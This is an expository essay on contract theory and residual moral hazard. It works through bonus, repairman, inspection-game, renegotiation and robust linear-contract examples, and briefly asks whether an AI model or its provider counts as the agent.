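# Residual moral hazard: what a principal can expect an agent, human or AI, to deliver under contract

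## The contract model and the meaning of residual moral hazard

Moral hazard is the problem that arises when one party, the agent, carries out a task for another, the principal, who bears the results but cannot observe the agent's actions. Economists study it in contract theory, which examines how payment and other terms affect what people do for one another. Residual moral hazard is the loss the hidden action still causes the principal under the best contract available to her.

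According to Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, fire insurers are said to have coined the term "moral hazard" in the nineteenth century to separate policyholders' carelessness from physical causes of loss, such as lightning or the type of construction. Adam Smith had already raised the underlying worry in 1776, when he wrote that company directors, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm*, their study of how conflicts between managers and investors shape companies, with that passage. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service on their behalf and delegate some authority to make decisions. They find the same problem in universities, government bureaus, unions and the co-authoring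 of their own paper.

### A bonus for work nobody sees

A small example illustrates most of the theory. A project is worth 120 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if he does not. Working costs him 20 in time and trouble, and not working costs nothing. The principal sees whether the project succeeded (the outcome) but not whether the agent worked (the hidden action). Teachers often start from this two-action, two-outcome form, as the lecture slides *Illustration of moral hazard* (2025) do.

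If the principal could see whether the agent worked, she would pay 20 for work and nothing otherwise. The project would bring in 0.8 × 120 = 96 on average, and she would keep 76. Economists call this arrangement the first best.

Once the action is hidden, a flat wage of 20 gives the agent no incentive to exert more effort, because he collects it either way. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo point out that an agent on a fixed wage chooses the effort he finds least burdensome. The principal may as well pay nothing, accept that the project will succeed four times in ten, and keep 48 on average.

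The principal can instead pay a bonus, b, only on success. The agent then expects 0.8b − 20 if he works and 0.4b if he doesn't. Working is at least as good for him when 0.8b − 20 ≥ 0.4b, so the bonus must be at least 50. This requirement is called incentive compatibility. The action the principal wants must also be the agent's best choice given the pay. Under a second requirement, the participation condition, the agent must expect at least as much from the contract as he could get elsewhere, which is zero in this example.

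A bonus of 50 more than meets the participation condition. The agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 50 = 40 and his work costs him 20, so he gains 20. This surplus is the agency rent, the pay above the least he would have accepted, which the principal leaves with him so that he acts as she wants. She keeps 96 − 40 = 56. This is the second best, the most she can get when she cannot see the work, and it is more than the 48 she would have had without an incentive.

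At a bonus of exactly 50, the agent is indifferent between working and not working. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) follows the usual convention and assumes that he then does what the principal prefers. This assumption matters little because a bonus of 51 would make him prefer to work and would cost the principal only 0.8 more on average.

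| Arrangement | Does the agent work? | Principal's expected profit | Agent's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible work, payment of 20 | Yes | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Hidden work, bonus of 50 | Yes | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| Hidden work, no incentive | No | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The totals in the first two rows are equal, so hidden action has only moved 20 from the principal to the agent here.

The rent results from the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. Economists call such a floor on what the agent can lose limited liability. Without it, the principal could pay 30 on success and charge the agent 20 on failure. The difference in pay between success and failure would still be 50, so he would still work, but his expected pay would be 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20, which just covers his cost, and her expected payoff would return to 76. This works only if the agent has 20 to lose and does not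 mind the risk. An agent who dislikes risk would want extra pay for bearing it, and Holmström notes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that the principal ultimately bears that burden too.

The size of the rent also depends on how well the outcome shows whether the agent worked. In this example, the rent equals the cost of working, multiplied by the probability that an idle agent succeeds, divided by the increase in the probability of success from working: 20 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 20. If an idle agent never succeeded, success would prove that the agent had worked, and the rent would be zero. If an idle agent succeeded six times in ten, the bonus would have to rise to 100 and the rent to 60. The principal would then keep 16 by paying for work and 72 by not paying for it. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,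 says agency rents depend on noise in the principal's estimate of the value produced, as well as the nature of the task and the degree of competition.

Real contracts have more than two outcomes, so it matters which ones the principal rewards. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and yields the middling or the good result with equal chances. High effort costs him 2 and yields the good result five times in six. If the principal pays 1 for the middling result and 3 for the good one, he chooses moderate effort and she nets 2 on average. If she pays only for the good result, still 3, he chooses high effort and she nets 3.5. Removing the payment for the middling result increases his effort because that payment rewarded moderate effort, which produces the middling result more often than high effort does.

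### Bad outcomes and deviations

The bonus of 50 is designed to get the agent to work, so work is the contracted action. The delivered action is what the agent actually does. Under this contract the two are always the same, but the project still fails one time in five.

A failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not work. The principal set the bonus and knows that working is his better choice, so she should attribute the failure to chance. The probability of failure is 0.6 if he does not work and 0.2 if he does. An observer who lacked the principal's knowledge and initially thought the agent equally likely to work or not would therefore put the probability that he did not work at 75% after a failure.

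A long record is more informative. Over a hundred similar projects, she should expect about twenty failures. Forty would be very hard to explain by bad luck and would fit an agent who skips the work about half the time.

A deviation is a delivered action that differs from the contracted one, and the same example shows what it can cost the principal. Suppose the work costs the agent 25, but the principal believes it costs 20 and offers the bonus of 50. The agent would get 40 − 25 = 15 from working and 20 from idleness, so he does not work. The project brings in 48 on average, of which she pays him 20 in bonuses he earned by luck. She keeps 28, which is half of what she forecast and well below the 48 she would have had by offering no bonus. Had she known the true cost, she would have offered none, because the bonus needed to make him work was 62.5, which would have left her only 46.

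### Three costs of agency

Jensen and Meckling split the costs of an agency relationship into three parts, and most later writers on the subject use this division.

The first is what the principal spends on monitoring. In the bonus example, an inspector who could reliably report whether the agent worked would let the principal pay 20 for the work itself, so she should hire one at any price below 20. In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling extend monitoring beyond observation to budget restrictions, operating rules and compensation policies, so the bonus itself counts as monitoring.

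The second cost is bonding, in which the agent spends resources to guarantee that he will not take certain harmful actions, or to ensure that the principal is compensated if he does. For example, the agent might buy insurance that pays the principal.

The third is the residual loss. Some gap usually remains between the agent's decisions and those that would serve the principal best, and the residual loss is the money value of what that gap costs her. Another footnote specifies that the gap is the one that remains given optimal monitoring and bonding, so the residual loss excludes money she loses because she wrote a careless contract.

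Residual loss is the established concept closest to residual moral hazard, but it does not cover everything in the bonus example. The agent in that example does exactly what the principal wants him to do, so the residual loss is zero by Jensen and Meckling's definition. The extra pay of 20 seems to belong with compensation policies, which they include under monitoring. The principal is still 20 worse off because she cannot see the agent work.

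### What "residual moral hazard" means

"Residual moral hazard" has no settled definition, and "moral hazard" itself is used in different enough ways to cause problems. Authors agree that something is hidden but differ on the standard they use to judge the agent's conduct.

Insurers compare a policyholder's behavior with how they would have behaved without cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defines moral hazard as the reduced incentive to take care once the insurer carries the risk. Insurers counter it with deductibles, premiums that reflect individual risk, inspections and refusals to pay, and Trout asks whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard. If they do, insured firms end up more careful than uninsured ones. Residual moral hazard measured this way can therefore be negative, unlike a loss measured from the first best.

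Other papers compare the agent's action with the best possible one. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) takes up Holmström's analysis of teams, in which each member bears the full cost of his own effort but receives only a share of what it adds. With four members and equal shares, each stops working when the next hour costs him more than a quarter of what it would produce, so the team does too little. *Mitigating Moral Hazard in Cyber Insurance Using Risk Preference Design* (2022) subtracts the insured party's action from the action that would be optimal under full information and calls the difference a "deviation". *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) likewise describes agents that deviate from the actions that would maximise the principal's objective.

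This last usage conflates two situations that a principal has good reason to distinguish. In one, the agent does less than the ideal, and the principal knew he would when she signed, which affects the price she should be willing to pay. In the other, he does something she did not contract for, which affects whether she can rely on the work at all.

Residual moral hazard will therefore mean what hidden action still costs the principal under the best available contract, with a separate name for each situation. The shortfall is the part she can work out in advance, and it takes two forms. One is extra pay, like the 20 in the bonus example. The other is a contracted action below the first best, which occurs if the project is worth 80 instead of 120. Work would still be worth its cost, and if the principal could see it, she would keep 64 − 20 = 44. Because she can't, paying the bonus of 50 leaves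 her 24, while offering no incentive leaves her 32. Her best contract therefore offers no incentive, the agent does not work, and she is 12 short of the first best, an amount that is lost rather than paid to the agent.

The other part is deviation, still in the narrow sense of a delivered action that differs from the contracted one. In the textbook contract model, deviation is zero by construction, because incentive compatibility means the agent gains nothing by departing from the contracted action. Deviation appears when the principal is mistaken about something, as she was about the agent who found the work harder than she thought.

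### The claim, and who the agent is

The arithmetic of the bonus implies that a principal who cannot observe her agent's actions can still forecast them, because she chose the incentives he responds to. Holmström draws this conclusion for a far more general contract model. If this claim is right, she should expect a shortfall and budget for it, but she should not expect the agent to deviate from the behavior she forecast. She will still see failures, and she can treat them as bad luck.

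When an AI system does the work, testing the claim requires first deciding whether the agent is the provider or the model. The provider is the company that sells access to the system and chooses which model to run and how much computation to spend on each request. The model is the trained system that carries out the task.

Writers on AI often leave open whether the agent is the model or its provider. Dütting and colleagues propose paying an AI marketing agent by results such as profit or audience engagement, in contrast to the per-token and subscription prices that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge, which are income to a company. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) observes that liability can motivate an agent to take reasonable care, and asks whether AI agents or their providers face any. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats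 the model as the agent, and holds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it selects its actions, can act on the contract. A provider that stands to earn 50 on success has an evident reason to care whether the project succeeds, but whether the same 50 motivates the model depends on how its developers trained it and on what it can do with the money.

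## The standard view that a principal can forecast an action she cannot see

In the bonus example, the agent could only work or not work, and the project could only succeed or fail. Holmström's general contract model removes both limits. The agent chooses a level of effort, e, which the principal does not see. Effort and luck produce an outcome, x, which both parties see. The principal pays the agent an amount, s(x), that depends only on that outcome.

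The agent in this contract model dislikes risk. Economists represent his tastes with a utility function, u, which measures his satisfaction and rises less with each extra unit of money. He therefore prefers a sure payment of 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100. Effort, e, reduces his satisfaction by c(e).

The agent's expected gain from an effort e is the average utility of his pay minus the cost of the effort, or G(e) = E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e). The symbol E stands for the average over luck at a given effort. The principal chooses a pay schedule and an effort level together:

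- maximise E[x − s(x) | e]
- subject to G(e) ≥ G(e′) for every other effort level e′ (incentive compatibility)
- and G(e) ≥ U (participation)

Here U is the utility the agent could get elsewhere. The principal's choices include effort, even though the agent supplies it, but incentive compatibility limits her to efforts he would choose under that pay schedule.

Holmström assumes that the two parties know each other's utility functions and agree on how likely each outcome is at each level of effort. With this information, the principal can work out the agent's decision and so "forecast the agent's behavior" without observing it.

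### Pay that follows the evidence

Suppose the agent has only two effort levels, high and low, and the principal wants the high one. Her best pay schedule satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

where f_H(x) and f_L(x) measure how likely the outcome x is under high and low effort. The left side rises with pay. On the right, λ sets the general level of pay, so that the agent accepts, and μ sets how strongly pay responds to the outcome, so that he prefers high effort. Both are positive. Pay therefore rises with the likelihood ratio f_H(x)/f_L(x), which measures how strongly the outcome points to high effort.

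The rule can reward a worse outcome more than a better one. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole 1993) gives an example with three levels of output. High effort yields the lowest, middle and highest output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and low effort yields them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The term in square brackets is then −0.25, −3 and 0.8. The principal pays most for the highest output and least for the middle one, because the middle output is four times as likely under low effort as under high effort. The lowest output is almost as likely under high effort as under low effort, so the principal penalizes it only mildly.

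A principal who follows this rule acts like a statistician estimating the agent's effort from results, even though, as in the bonus example, she already knows from the contract she chose that he worked. Holmström calls this quite surprising. He had already raised the point in a footnote to his 1979 paper, *Moral hazard and observability*, where he admits that the statistical reading is not quite accurate but thinks it matches how people reason in practice.

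A principal has reason to penalize an agent for a poor outcome even when she is sure he worked. She sets the penalty before he acts, and he works because of it. When she later applies it, she is following the contract, and her opinion of him need not change. If agents expected her to waive the penalty whenever she was sure they had worked, they would stop working.

### When hidden effort costs nothing

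Holmström lists three cases in which the principal gets the first best even though she can't see the effort.

If output depends only on the agent's effort and not on luck, the principal can pay a fixed wage when output reaches the level that first-best effort produces, and nothing when it falls short.

Another is an agent who does not mind risk. The principal can sell him the project. In the bonus example, an agent who owned the project would expect 0.8 × 120 − 20 = 76 from working and 48 from idleness. He would therefore work, and she could charge him 76 in advance. The sale fails if he does not have 76, which is why limited liability left her with a shortfall.

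The remaining case depends on outcomes that only a slacking agent can produce. Suppose output equals effort plus a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, and first-best effort is 1. The principal pays a flat wage for output of 1 or more and imposes a heavy penalty below that. An agent who supplies first-best effort always produces at least 1, so he bears no risk. If he cuts his effort to 0.9, he has a 10% chance of being penalized.

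The economist James Mirrlees found that luck that follows a bell curve comes close to this. If output averages 0 under low effort and 1 under high effort, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, an output of −4 is about 90 times as likely under low effort as under high effort. The ratio grows without limit as output falls. The principal can therefore get as close to the first best as she likes by punishing only extremely bad results, and punishing them ever more harshly. Holmström considers the example extremely unrealistic. Real agents have only so much to lose, and most real outcomes leave some doubt about what the agent did.

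### A repairman's effort

An example in Holmström's 1979 paper, about a repairman, shows how large a shortfall ordinary luck produces. The repairman's effort, a, determines how long a machine runs on average before it next breaks down. The actual running time, x, follows an exponential distribution, in which short runs are common and a few are very long. Each unit of running time is worth 1 to the owner. The repairman gets utility 2√w from a payment w, and his effort reduces his utility by a².

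For this case the likelihood-ratio rule reduces to √s(x) = λ + a(x − a), and the owner does best to contract for the effort a that solves 4a³ + 2λa = 1. The multiplier λ is also the weight on the repairman's welfare relative to the owner's profit in the bargain. At λ = 1/2, the solution is a = 1/2 and the pay schedule is s(x) = (x/2 + 1/4)².

The owner can check the forecast by calculating the repairman's expected utility at different levels of effort. A payment of (x/2 + 1/4)² gives him utility of x + 1/2. Running time x averages a, his effort, so his expected utility is a + 1/2 − a² after subtracting a² for the disutility of effort. This is 0.5 if he does nothing, peaks at 0.75 when his effort is 1/2, and falls to 0.5 at an effort of 1, so he chooses 1/2.

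If the owner could see the repairman's effort, the best arrangement at the same λ would pay him a flat wage of 1/4 for an effort of 1. Holmström compares the two cases by adding the owner's profit to half of the repairman's utility, which gives 3/4 when she can see his effort and 9/16 when she cannot.

That comparison mixes two changes, because the repairman is much better off under the hidden-effort contract. To isolate the owner's loss, we can compare her earnings under that contract with what she would earn if effort were visible and the repairman had to be equally well off. She would then contract for an effort of about 0.76.

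| | Hidden effort | Visible effort, same λ | Visible effort, same gain to repairman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Average pay | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Owner's average profit | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Repairman's gain (utility) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

On this measure, hidden effort costs the owner 0.13, about two-fifths of the profit she could otherwise have made. She can calculate the full loss before she signs the contract.

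She can say much less about any single repair. The machine will run for 0.5 on average, but 63% of repairs will last less than that. About one in ten will last less than 0.05, and one in twenty will last more than 1.5. The repairman's pay varies just as widely, from about 0.06 for an immediate breakdown to 1 for a run of 1.5, even though his effort is the same every time. With the basic theory, she can forecast the action exactly but the outcome only on average. Over a hundred repairs, the average running time will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

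Better information makes effort cheaper to obtain, even when the principal can already forecast that effort exactly. Holmström extends the example to a machine that can also fail because of a component outside the repairman's control. If the owner can tell which component failed, she pays him more for the same running time when the fault was not in his part, so he bears less risk for the same incentive. Under the assumptions of his contract model, Holmström proves that any signal that adds information about the agent's action, even a noisy one from casual supervision, allows a contract that leaves both parties better off. If a check reveals the action exactly and the penalty can be severe enough, a very small chance of a check is sufficient.

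### When the action itself is random

A small chance of a check works only if the agent believes the principal will carry it out. Otherwise, the principal must forecast the agent's action on a different basis.

In one example of what economists call an inspection game, an employer pays an employee 100, or nothing if she inspects and catches him shirking. Work costs him 40, an inspection costs her 10, and they choose at the same time. If he were certain to work, she would save the 10 by not inspecting. But if she were certain not to inspect, he would shirk, and then she would want to inspect, so the only stable result is for both to be unpredictable.

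In equilibrium, each side's probability makes the other indifferent. The employee gets 60 by working and 100(1 − p) by shirking, where p is the probability that the employer inspects, so he is indifferent when she inspects 40% of the time. An inspection costs her 10 and saves her 100 if he is shirking, so she is indifferent when he shirks 10% of the time. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, note that a single round of the game has no other equilibrium.

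Each instance of shirking is a deviation, because the wage is for work. But the employer understands the employee correctly and expects some shirking. She can forecast that the employee will shirk on about a hundred of a thousand jobs, but not which ones.

The shirking rate responds to incentives in unexpected ways. If the work becomes more unpleasant and costs the employee 60, he still shirks 10% of the time, but the employer inspects 60% of the time instead of 40%. If he must pay her a fine of 50 when caught, the shirking rate falls from 10% to 10/150, or about 7%, because catching him is worth more to her. If she must instead pay him a bonus of 10 when she inspects and finds him working, the rate rises from 10% to 20/110, or about 18%, because inspecting is more expensive. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) states the general prediction that fines reduce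 non-compliance and bonuses for compliance increase it.

The employee's behaviour is no longer random if the employer can commit in advance to how often she will inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. If the inspector can commit to the probabilities in advance, the other side acts legally for as long as inspections remain. In the example, an employer who could commit to inspecting 41% of the time would make shirking worth 59 to the employee, against 60 for working, so he would always work. If his work is worth 150 to her, she would keep 45.9 on average, compared with 35 without commitment. But once she is sure he is working, each inspection wastes 10, so she needs an outside auditor or something similar to hold her to the plan.

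### Renegotiation

The same weakness affects pay. The repairman's contract makes his pay risky so that he will work. After he has finished the repair, but before anyone knows how long the machine will run, the risk serves no purpose. His utility from pay averages 1, and a sure payment of 0.25 would give him the same. The owner expects to pay 0.31 under the contract, so she would save 0.06 by offering him the sure payment, and he would have no reason to refuse. A repairman who expects this offer would not work in the first place, since 0.25 for no effort gives him a utility of 1, compared with 0.75 for keeping to the contract.

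*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) shows that a principal who can renegotiate at this point cannot get high effort from the agent with certainty. In equilibrium the agent randomises over effort levels. The best contract offers him a menu, with safe pay for an agent who made little effort and risky pay for one who made a lot.

A numerical example shows why some agents have to slack. Suppose high effort succeeds with probability 0.8 and low effort with probability 0.4. The agent's utility from pay is again 2√w, high effort costs him 1 unit of utility, and he needs a utility of at least 2 to take the job. The cheapest contract that makes high effort worthwhile for him pays 3.06 for success and 0.25 for failure, or 2.50 on average. For low effort, a fixed wage of 1 is enough.

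After the agents have acted, the principal could offer everyone a guaranteed 2.25. Those who worked hard would accept, saving her 0.25 each, but those who slacked would accept too, costing her an extra 1.25 each. The offer is profitable only if more than five in six worked hard. If she removed only part of the risk, she would overpay those who slacked by less, and some offer of this kind becomes profitable once more than two-thirds worked hard. Two-thirds is therefore the largest share of hard workers that the contract can sustain. In the working-paper version, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) derive the general formula for this limit and find that extra pay can sometimes raise it. In this example, adding 1 to everyone's utility would raise the limit to three-quarters.

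The outcome of renegotiation depends a lot on who makes the offers. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, reviews work by Ma and by Matthews in which the agent proposes the new terms and the original second best survives. An agent who asks for safer pay gives the principal reason to suspect that he slacked, so one who worked hard doesn't ask. Wickelgren finds that the limit on high effort returns if the number of bargaining rounds is known and the principal makes even one of the offers, and that the problem can become worse if nobody knows how many rounds there will be.

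This kind of renegotiation requires time between the work and its result, as when a manager makes an investment that takes five years to pay off. If a bonus is due the day after the work, the parties have little time to renegotiate.

### What the forecast assumes

A principal who doesn't know some fact about an agent may still be able to forecast what agents like him do on average, if she knows which fact she is missing and how it varies among them. She is worse off if she is confident about that fact but wrong.

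The contract model requires the principal to know the agent's preferences. Suppose the repairman discovers, after signing, that effort costs him 2a² instead of a². He chooses an effort of 1/4, and the owner's profit is half of what she forecast. If she had known that half of all repair jobs turn out this way, she would have forecast an average effort of 3/8 under the same contract. That forecast would have been correct on average, even though no repairman supplies exactly 3/8. Holmström's 1979 paper models this situation. When the agent learns something about the task after signing, the principal can predict his action for each thing he might learn, but she does not know which he has learned.

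The principal and the agent must also hold the same beliefs about what effort achieves. In the bonus example, work raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. An agent who thinks it raises the chance only to 0.6 expects to gain just 10 from the bonus of 50 by working. Working costs him 20, so he does not work. The principal then keeps 28 on average, not the 56 she expected. An agent who thinks work raises the chance to 0.9 would have worked for a bonus of 40, so the principal pays him more than she had to.

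The principal's list of the agent's possible actions may also be incomplete. In Holmström's lecture, for example, a salesperson who sees that this month's target is out of reach holds back sales for the next month. Even with a complete list, the principal can go wrong by checking only the options close to the one she wants. Economists often take this shortcut, called the first-order approach. They verify that the agent gains nothing from slightly more or slightly less effort and assume that larger changes are no better for him. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) point out in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* that the shortcut is generally not valid. An academic who would not leave the office a minute early might still prefer to spend the whole day at home. The shortcut is safe under standard conditions that Stole describes as very strong. An effort of 1/2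 is the repairman's best choice among all his options, because his expected gain rises steadily up to that level and falls steadily after it.

No pay schedule can induce certain actions. Stole gives the example of an action that takes more effort than another but produces the same chances of each outcome. If careful cleaning has no effect on when the machine breaks down, no payment based on running time will make the repairman clean it carefully.

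The principal can also forecast the action only if the agent has one best choice or breaks ties in the principal's favour. Holmström assumes both where he needs them, and he admits that uniqueness is very hard to verify outside particular examples. An ordinary tie, like the one in the bonus example, is harmless. The renegotiation problem, however, depends on ties, because the right share of agents will slack only if agents are indifferent between working and slacking. Fudenberg and Tirole deal with this by assuming that agents differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and that the principal cannot see these differences. Each agent then has a clear preference, and the principal faces nearly the same proportions of working and slacking agents as before.

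The pay must also be enforceable. Stole's version assumes that a court can verify the outcome and that the principal will not alter the contract later. If the principal could deny that the project had succeeded, a bonus of exactly 50 would not motivate an agent who had any doubt about being paid. With a bonus of 55, the agent works only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of collecting it when he succeeds. Where no court can check the outcome, Holmström suggests that an employer's concern for her reputation in the labour market can make her promise to pay credible. A contract that relies on a court can also reward only the results the court can measure, which may be only part of what the principal wants.

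Finally, the agent has to choose what is best for him. At a bonus of 50 his two options are equally good, so an agent who decides carelessly, or by tossing a coin, works half the time. The principal then keeps 42 on average, less than the 48 she would keep with no bonus. A larger bonus would make working the clearer choice and presumably make mistakes rarer, but at a bonus of 60 she keeps only 48, the same as with no bonus, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

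## The objection that the principal does not know everything the agent can do

The forecast in the standard contract model requires the principal to have a complete list of the agent's possible actions. A principal who hires a specialist rarely has one, and she often hires him because he knows ways of doing the work that she doesn't. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies what such a principal can still be sure of. In its model, the principal knows some of the agent's actions and knows there may be others, but not how likely those are. She judges each contract by the average profit it guarantees her, whatever the unknown actions turn out to be.

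### A floor under her profit

Suppose the principal knows of one productive action, which yields output worth 100 on average and costs the agent 25. The agent can also do nothing, which costs nothing and yields nothing. If these were his only options, she could offer him a quarter of the output. He would receive 25 on average, which just covers his cost, and she would keep 75.

Now suppose that he may have other options. She offers him half of the output instead. This is a linear contract, one that pays the agent a fixed share of the measured outcome. She can then reason as follows:

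- The known action would give the agent half of 100, less his cost of 25, which is 25.
- Whatever he does instead must be worth at least 25 to him, or he would not choose it.
- No action costs him less than zero, so his expected pay must be at least 25.
- His pay is half of the output, so expected output must be at least 50.
- She keeps the other half, so her expected profit is at least 25.

She can count on a minimum profit, but she cannot predict what he will do. If he knows a method that yields 200 at a cost of 60, he gains 40 by using it and she makes 100. If he knows a shortcut that yields 52 at no cost, he gains 26 by taking it and she makes 26, about half of the 50 she would have made from the known action. In both cases he deviates from the contracted action because the alternative is best for him. She checked that the known action was better for him than doing nothing, but she could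 not compare it with actions she didn't know about.

For any share α, the same steps give a floor of (1 − α)/α × (100α − 25). Carroll shows that the best share is the square root of the ratio of the known action's cost to its expected output, which here is √(25/100) = 1/2.

| Agent's share | What he can secure | Floor under output | Floor under her profit | Her profit if he takes the known action |
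|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.40 | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 35 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 68.8 | 13.8 | 20 |

To secure the floor, the principal raises the share from a quarter to a half, which costs her 25 of profit if the agent turns out to have no other options.

The worst case is also rather extreme, because the agent can produce 50 for free. If the principal knows that output always costs the agent at least a tenth of its value, a half share guarantees her 31.25. Carroll proves that a linear contract is still best when she has this kind of knowledge.

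### Why a fixed share

A bonus for reaching a target gives a weaker guarantee than a share of output. Suppose the known action produces 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A bonus of 66.7 for any output of 100 or more then costs the principal 50 on average, the same as a half share. But the agent would prefer a free action that produces 100 slightly more than 37.5% of the time and otherwise nothing, which would leave the principal with only about 12.5 on average. No bonus on that target, whatever its size, guarantees the principal more than 13.4.

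The bonus fails because the agent can collect it without producing much for the principal. Under a fixed share, his pay cannot rise unless her profit rises in proportion. Carroll uses this to prove that no other pay schedule gives her a higher guaranteed profit than the best linear one. For any schedule, there is a straight line that passes through the worst average result the schedule allows and lies on or above the schedule at every level of output. If the principal pays according to that line, the agent can secure at least as much as before, and her profit now rises in step with his pay, so her guaranteed profit is at least as high. Any constant payment in the line does not affect his choice, so she can drop it and pay him only a share of output.

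The floor is the same whether the principal suspects that the agent has many actions she doesn't know about or just one, as long as that one could be anything.

The principal can do better by choosing the share at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that whenever the best single linear contract pays a positive share, drawing at random between linear contracts gives a strictly higher floor. In the example, she could toss a coin between shares of 0.4 and 0.6 and tell the agent the result before he acts. Each share on its own has a floor below 25. But the free action that hurts her most under 0.4 yields 37.5, and an agent offered 0.6 prefers the known action, which leaves her with 40. No single set of options is worst for both shares, and her average profit cannot fall below about 29. This assumes that she judges the coin toss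 by her average profit, and that the agent's options don't depend on how the coin lands.

### What the floor needs

The argument starts from the pay the agent can secure, so it requires that he value pay. If he is indifferent to money, the principal has no guaranteed minimum, which matters if the agent is an AI model.

The principal's floor is lower if the agent gets something from the work besides money. Suppose an unknown action could bring him a private benefit worth up to 11, such as experience he can sell elsewhere. At a half share he might accept expected pay of 14, and her floor falls to 14. Raising his share to 0.6 lifts her floor to 16. Once private benefits can reach 75, the whole net value of the known action, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll says his contract model is unsuitable for such cases, and gives the example of an agent who might be able to steal all of the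 output.

The other condition is that outcomes cannot fall below zero. Suppose the agent can do damage, so that the outcome can be as low as −100. The principal pays him half of any positive output and, because of limited liability, nothing otherwise. If a gamble costs the agent nothing and yields 200 with probability 0.26 and −100 otherwise, his expected pay is 26, so he prefers it to the known action. The principal expects 0.26 × 100 − 0.74 × 100 = −48. The contract that guaranteed her a profit of 25 now allows an average loss of 48, because the agent shares the gains but not the losses.

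Carroll notes in a footnote that the best contract in this situation pays the agent a share of the distance between the outcome and the worst possible outcome. He then loses pay when he does damage, but the principal has to pay him for merely avoiding damage. If the worst outcome is −44, the best share is 5/12 and her floor is 5. The agent receives about 18 even when he produces nothing. In general, if the outcome can fall to −L, the best floor is 125 − 10√(100 + L), which reaches zero when L is 56.25. If L is larger, no contract guarantees her a profit from hiring him, even though the known action is as productive as before.

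Selling the agent the project would also solve this problem, because the principal would not need to know anything about his other options. But he would need enough money to pay her 75 and cover the damage.

### Options that one side has not thought of

Carroll's principal at least knows that her list of the agent's possible actions is incomplete. In *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2023) study a principal who hasn't thought of some options and an agent who knows this. Their contract model has no payments. The agent can tell the principal about further actions before she decides which ones to allow.

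One of their applications is a procurement manager who chooses products for a head office. Suppose products range from 0 to 1 in sophistication, every point is equally likely to be the manager's ideal for a given job, and the office always prefers a product 0.1 below that ideal. Only the manager learns what the job needs. An office that knew every product would let him choose any product up to 0.8. If the office doesn't know about the products around 0.8, the manager does best to disclose everything except the products between about 0.72 and 0.88. The office must then set the limit at about 0.72, which is too low, or at 0.88, which is too high by the same amount, and it chooses 0.88. Its average loss, measured by the squared distance between the product the manager chooses and the one the office would have chosen, rises by about 10%.

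Auster and Pavoni have some evidence for this pattern. In a survey of about 1,400 retail investors in Italy, the less knowledgeable ones reported that their advisers offered them fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme.

A principal who lists what is permitted, rather than what is forbidden, gives the agent a reason to tell her about actions she has not thought of, because he may not take them unless she adds them to the list. She can also let him propose additions once he has seen the job. This can benefit both of them, although he will then disclose less at the start. But the list works only if she can see what the agent does. Otherwise she cannot tell a permitted action from an unlisted one, and she has to go back to relying on pay.

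Most research on unawareness concerns the opposite case, in which the agent has overlooked something. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012), the agent does not realise that he can choose his effort and works at a habitual level. The principal knows this level and decides whether to tell him he has a choice.

In the example of Holmström's repairman, the owner kept 0.19 under the best incentive contract, and the repairman's gain was 0.75. Suppose he works at an effort of 0.6 out of habit. A flat wage of 0.31 gives him the same gain and leaves her 0.29. If she offers him incentives and explains what they are for, he realises that he could work less, and she keeps only 0.19 again. Von Thadden and Zhao prove that the principal should say nothing when the agent's habit is close enough to first-best effort. For the repairman, that means a habit between about 0.39 and 1.05.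 Above that range she should speak up even though he works very hard, because she has to pay him enough to make up for the effort.

Repairmen who have worked out that effort is optional will take the flat wage and do nothing. An owner who must offer everyone the same wage gains from staying silent about this only if fewer than about one in six know it. If she can offer a menu of contracts, silence can still benefit her when a larger share know, but von Thadden and Zhao show that once enough of them do, she does best to explain the choice to everyone and pay for results.

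The owner can forecast the habitual repairman's effort exactly, but her forecast is fragile because it relies on his habits, not his incentives. If a colleague told him that nobody checks, his effort could fall from 0.6 to zero with no change in the contract.

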